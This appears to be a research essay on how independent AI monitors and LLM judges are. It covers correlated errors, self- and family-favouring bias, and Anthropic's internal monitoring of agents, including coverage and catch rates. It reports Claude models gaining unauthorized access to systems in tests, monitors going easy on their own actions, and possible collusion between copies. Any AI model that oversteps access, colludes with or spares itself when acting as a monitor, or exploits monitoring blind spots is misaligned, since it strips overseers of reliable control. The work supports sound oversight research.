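Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The cause is still unclear, but question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, because harder questions produced only slightly more similarity. The models date from early 2025 or before, so today's best models could be more alike or less. If the trend has continued, monitors from other developers are becoming less independent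 while agents' mistakes become harder for people to find.

### Nine judges with about two opinions

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation used in the two-check formula, though on a language task rather than on agents' actions. Nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human readers chose.

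The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. In the two-check example, that would let 4.5% of dangerous plans past both checks. Kohli also converts the correlation into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

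A majority vote of all nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on the pairs that most people found clear, and to 2.0 on a separate test with fixed answers.

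Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. The average correlation was 0.39 for models from different companies and 0.44 for the two pairs that shared a company. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, no pair was two copies of the same model. Two copies given the same question and settings would give nearly the same answers, so their correlation would be close to 1. A copy that monitors an agent has a different task from the agent, which should lower the correlation somewhat. Even so, using any other model probably brings the largest gain in independence, and choosing one from another company may add less.

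A monitoring system could also raise an alarm whenever any one monitor objects, rather than take a majority vote, so that a dangerous action gets through only if every monitor misses it. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 5.1% of the sentence pairs, while a single judge was wrong on 32% on average. The extra judges are therefore very useful under this rule, although independent judges would hardly ever have all been wrong together. The drawback is false alarms, because at least one judge was wrong on 71% of the pairs.

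### Judges also favour their relatives

A judge can be too generous toward other models that make the same mistakes it does. In another experiment by Goel and colleagues, nine judges marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Llama got 51% of those right, and Qwen2.5 7B got 41%.

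After adjusting for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Shared false beliefs could explain this without favouritism. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, because they can't give credit for a right answer they believe is wrong. A weak monitor might therefore raise false alarms about a stronger agent's correct work.

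A judge can also be related to a model through the model's training data. In *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained copies of a small model on each teacher's answers, then had the teachers compare the student models.

Their score measures how far each judge's support for its own student exceeds the average support from the two judges. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons and Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o is 20% above it. If Gemini favours its own student just as much, the score for the pair is 20%. These are the scores for GPT and Gemini judges with a Mistral student:

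| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Judge's output had trained that model | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series (such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series (such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

The bias shrinks as the relationship becomes more distant, but the older judges were also weaker, which might have made them less sensitive to style. The bias was close to zero when the two teachers were GPT-4o and Llama, so not every judge favours its students.

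When asked to identify their students' answers, the judges were right 30% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing. A small trained classifier identified the teacher 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the answers did carry the teachers' style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

A monitor could be biased in favor of another company's agent if that agent was trained on the monitor's outputs. Kimi's writing resembles Claude's, so the two may be less independent than models from different developers would normally be. But Li and colleagues found the least bias on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, so a monitor may be less biased when asked whether an agent uploaded a particular file than when asked how reasonable the upload was.

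*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour their own model family when they aren't rating their own text. Models from four open families answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

The obvious way to look for bias is to ask whether the Qwen judge prefers Qwen's answers to the others. By that measure, Qwen had a bias of 16 points and Yi had none. But Qwen also wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Awuni and colleagues instead compared the support that each family's answers received from different judges:

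| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |

Every family gained between 3.4 and 8.4 points before rounding. The same-family effect remained when the researchers took human ratings of a sample into account. Adjusting for how predictable each answer was to the judge reduced the effect in their regression by 61%. This fits the idea that judges score familiar text higher, but it doesn't prove that familiarity was the cause.

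Awuni and colleagues compared a panel of all four families with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates, and 18.5% of the outcomes differed. Some of those differences probably had nothing to do with family, because the judges reversed their verdicts in 55% of cases when the two answers swapped places. The Gemma judge did so in 79%. For a developer choosing among these judges, avoiding Gemma would matter more than avoiding a judge from the candidate's family.

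### What Anthropic does

In early 2026, the model that Anthropic's staff used most was Claude Opus 4.6, and the main monitor for its coding work was the slightly older Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes the process:

1. For more than 90% of employees, the monitor runs on at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands. It also sees the agent's other actions in the same session.
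2. It raises about 10,000 alarms a week, and a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 discards common kinds of false alarm.
3. Sonnet 4.5 summarizes what is left. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

Anthropic tested the monitor on four sets of dangerous transcripts. The monitor caught 91% of 187 subtle attacks, all 37 simple attacks written by Claude Sonnet 3.7, 98% of 46 attacks from outside researchers, and all five real transcripts that staff had altered to include an attack. Anthropic didn't test the classifier or the process as a whole. If the classifier discarded 10% of the genuine alarms, the share of subtle attacks caught would fall from 91% to 82%. All the automated steps use Claude, so a blind spot that Claude models share could affect them all.

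None of these four results compares the monitor's verdicts on its own actions with its verdicts on other models' actions, so they can't show whether it is lenient toward itself. Anthropic came closer to testing this when it told models that they were grading their own outputs. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed almost no self-preference, while Sonnet 4.5, the model that decides which alarms to discard, showed a modest amount on ambiguous questions. Anthropic stated the authorship outright, though, and in the experiments by Khullar and colleagues, stating authorship had much less effect than implying it.

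Anthropic also staged a small number of scenarios in which a misaligned monitor might want to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. It saw nothing concerning, though Opus 4.5 did most of the grading. To check some of its other automated scoring, staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts, including some they picked without using the model's scores. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. This is better evidence because it doesn't rely on Claude's judgement, but a small random sample is unlikely to include a rare and serious failure.

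METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers an earlier report on Opus 4.6 that used the same staged scenarios. METR expects that models can tell such scenarios are artificial, so good behaviour in them isn't very informative. It also warns that text that makes the agent misbehave might work on the monitor too. This is more likely if the monitor has the same weights as the agent, which is another reason to use a different model.

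METR recommends raising monitoring coverage from 10% to nearly 100%. For important reviews, it recommends using several different models and having people verify their judgements. One of its examples is a check in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*. Opus 4.5 alone scored the company's training tasks from 0 to 100 for whether they might encourage a model to seek power. No task scored above 18, but the result depends on a single model's judgement. METR hasn't always avoided same-model review itself. Its later investigation of the attack on Hugging Face relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse transcripts that included some of Sol's.

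Anthropic also uses Claude to look for past misconduct by Claude. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. The company searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. Claude found the four known incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring about incidents like those four, but it can't rule out other kinds that Claude tends to overlook. An earlier search had missed the fourth incident because it didn't identify the relevant transcripts as having internet access, and staff later found them while gathering material for METR.

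These arrangements may have changed since February. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 has a new appendix on internal monitoring and includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. METR's outside review of the misalignment section also had limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, though it made no redactions.

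### Choosing a monitor

The main options differ in more than independence:

| Monitor | Capability | Independence from the agent | Cost | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Same as the agent | Lowest | Very low as a follow-up question | No new company sees the data |
| Weaker model from the same developer | Lower | Somewhat higher | Low | No new company sees the data |
| Another developer's closed model | Can match the agent | Higher, with many shared errors | A full reading of each transcript | Another company sees the data |
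| Another developer's open-weight model | Usually somewhat lower | Higher, with many shared errors | A full reading, plus hardware | Data can stay in-house |
| Mixed panel | Depends on how it combines verdicts | Higher than most single models | A full reading for each member | Depends on the members |
| People | Varies, and slow on long transcripts | Highest | Very high for each action | Staff see the data |

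The best argument for using the same model as the monitor is that it takes less compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after it replies. The check reuses the stored computations and adds only a short instruction and a few words of output, while another model might have to process 100,000 tokens for a long coding session.

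With Claude Fable 5, this check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger, separate classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, so each method catches things that the other doesn't. But the percentages are measured against the classifier's labels, so they don't count harm that both methods miss. Zhang and colleagues were also mainly looking for harmful requests by users, whereas Khullar and colleagues found the most leniency when a model was asked in this way about its own dangerous action.

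A weaker model from the same developer is a common compromise. Anthropic had used Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 as monitors, but found Opus 4.5 more effective. A weaker monitor has to be considerably more independent of the agent to make up for its extra misses, and a model from the same developer may not be.

The clearest evidence for using another developer's model is the false-label experiment by Lynch and colleagues, in which Claude judges mislabelled a Claude model's refusals far more often than other developers' models did. Those models might lose that advantage on issues more likely to bias GPT or Gemini. A developer could also have trouble sending confidential transcripts to a competitor. Even Anthropic's in-house monitor doesn't cover some employees, because their work involves user data that needs stronger privacy protections. Running an open-weight model on the developer's own machines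 avoids sharing data with a competitor, though the model may be less capable.

People are the most independent reviewers, but they can't read everything, and they become careless when almost everything they see is harmless. Anthropic reports that its employees' review of individual commands appears weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. Most of these employees also let the agent change code without asking. Kohli estimates that ten human readers provide four to six independent opinions, compared with about two from nine models, but this comparison is biased towards people because human readers also decided which answers were correct. Human review is probably most useful for serious alarms and for a random sample of transcripts not preselected by a model.

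A developer could combine these options. The agent's own model could answer a follow-up question about every action, which takes little compute, while a strong model from another developer reads all irreversible actions and a sample of the rest. To choose that second model, the developer should test candidates on dangerous actions the agent actually took that the first check missed. Suppose there are 20 such actions. If a model closely related to the agent's catches 5 of them and a model with a worse overall score catches 12, the model with the worse score is the better second monitor.
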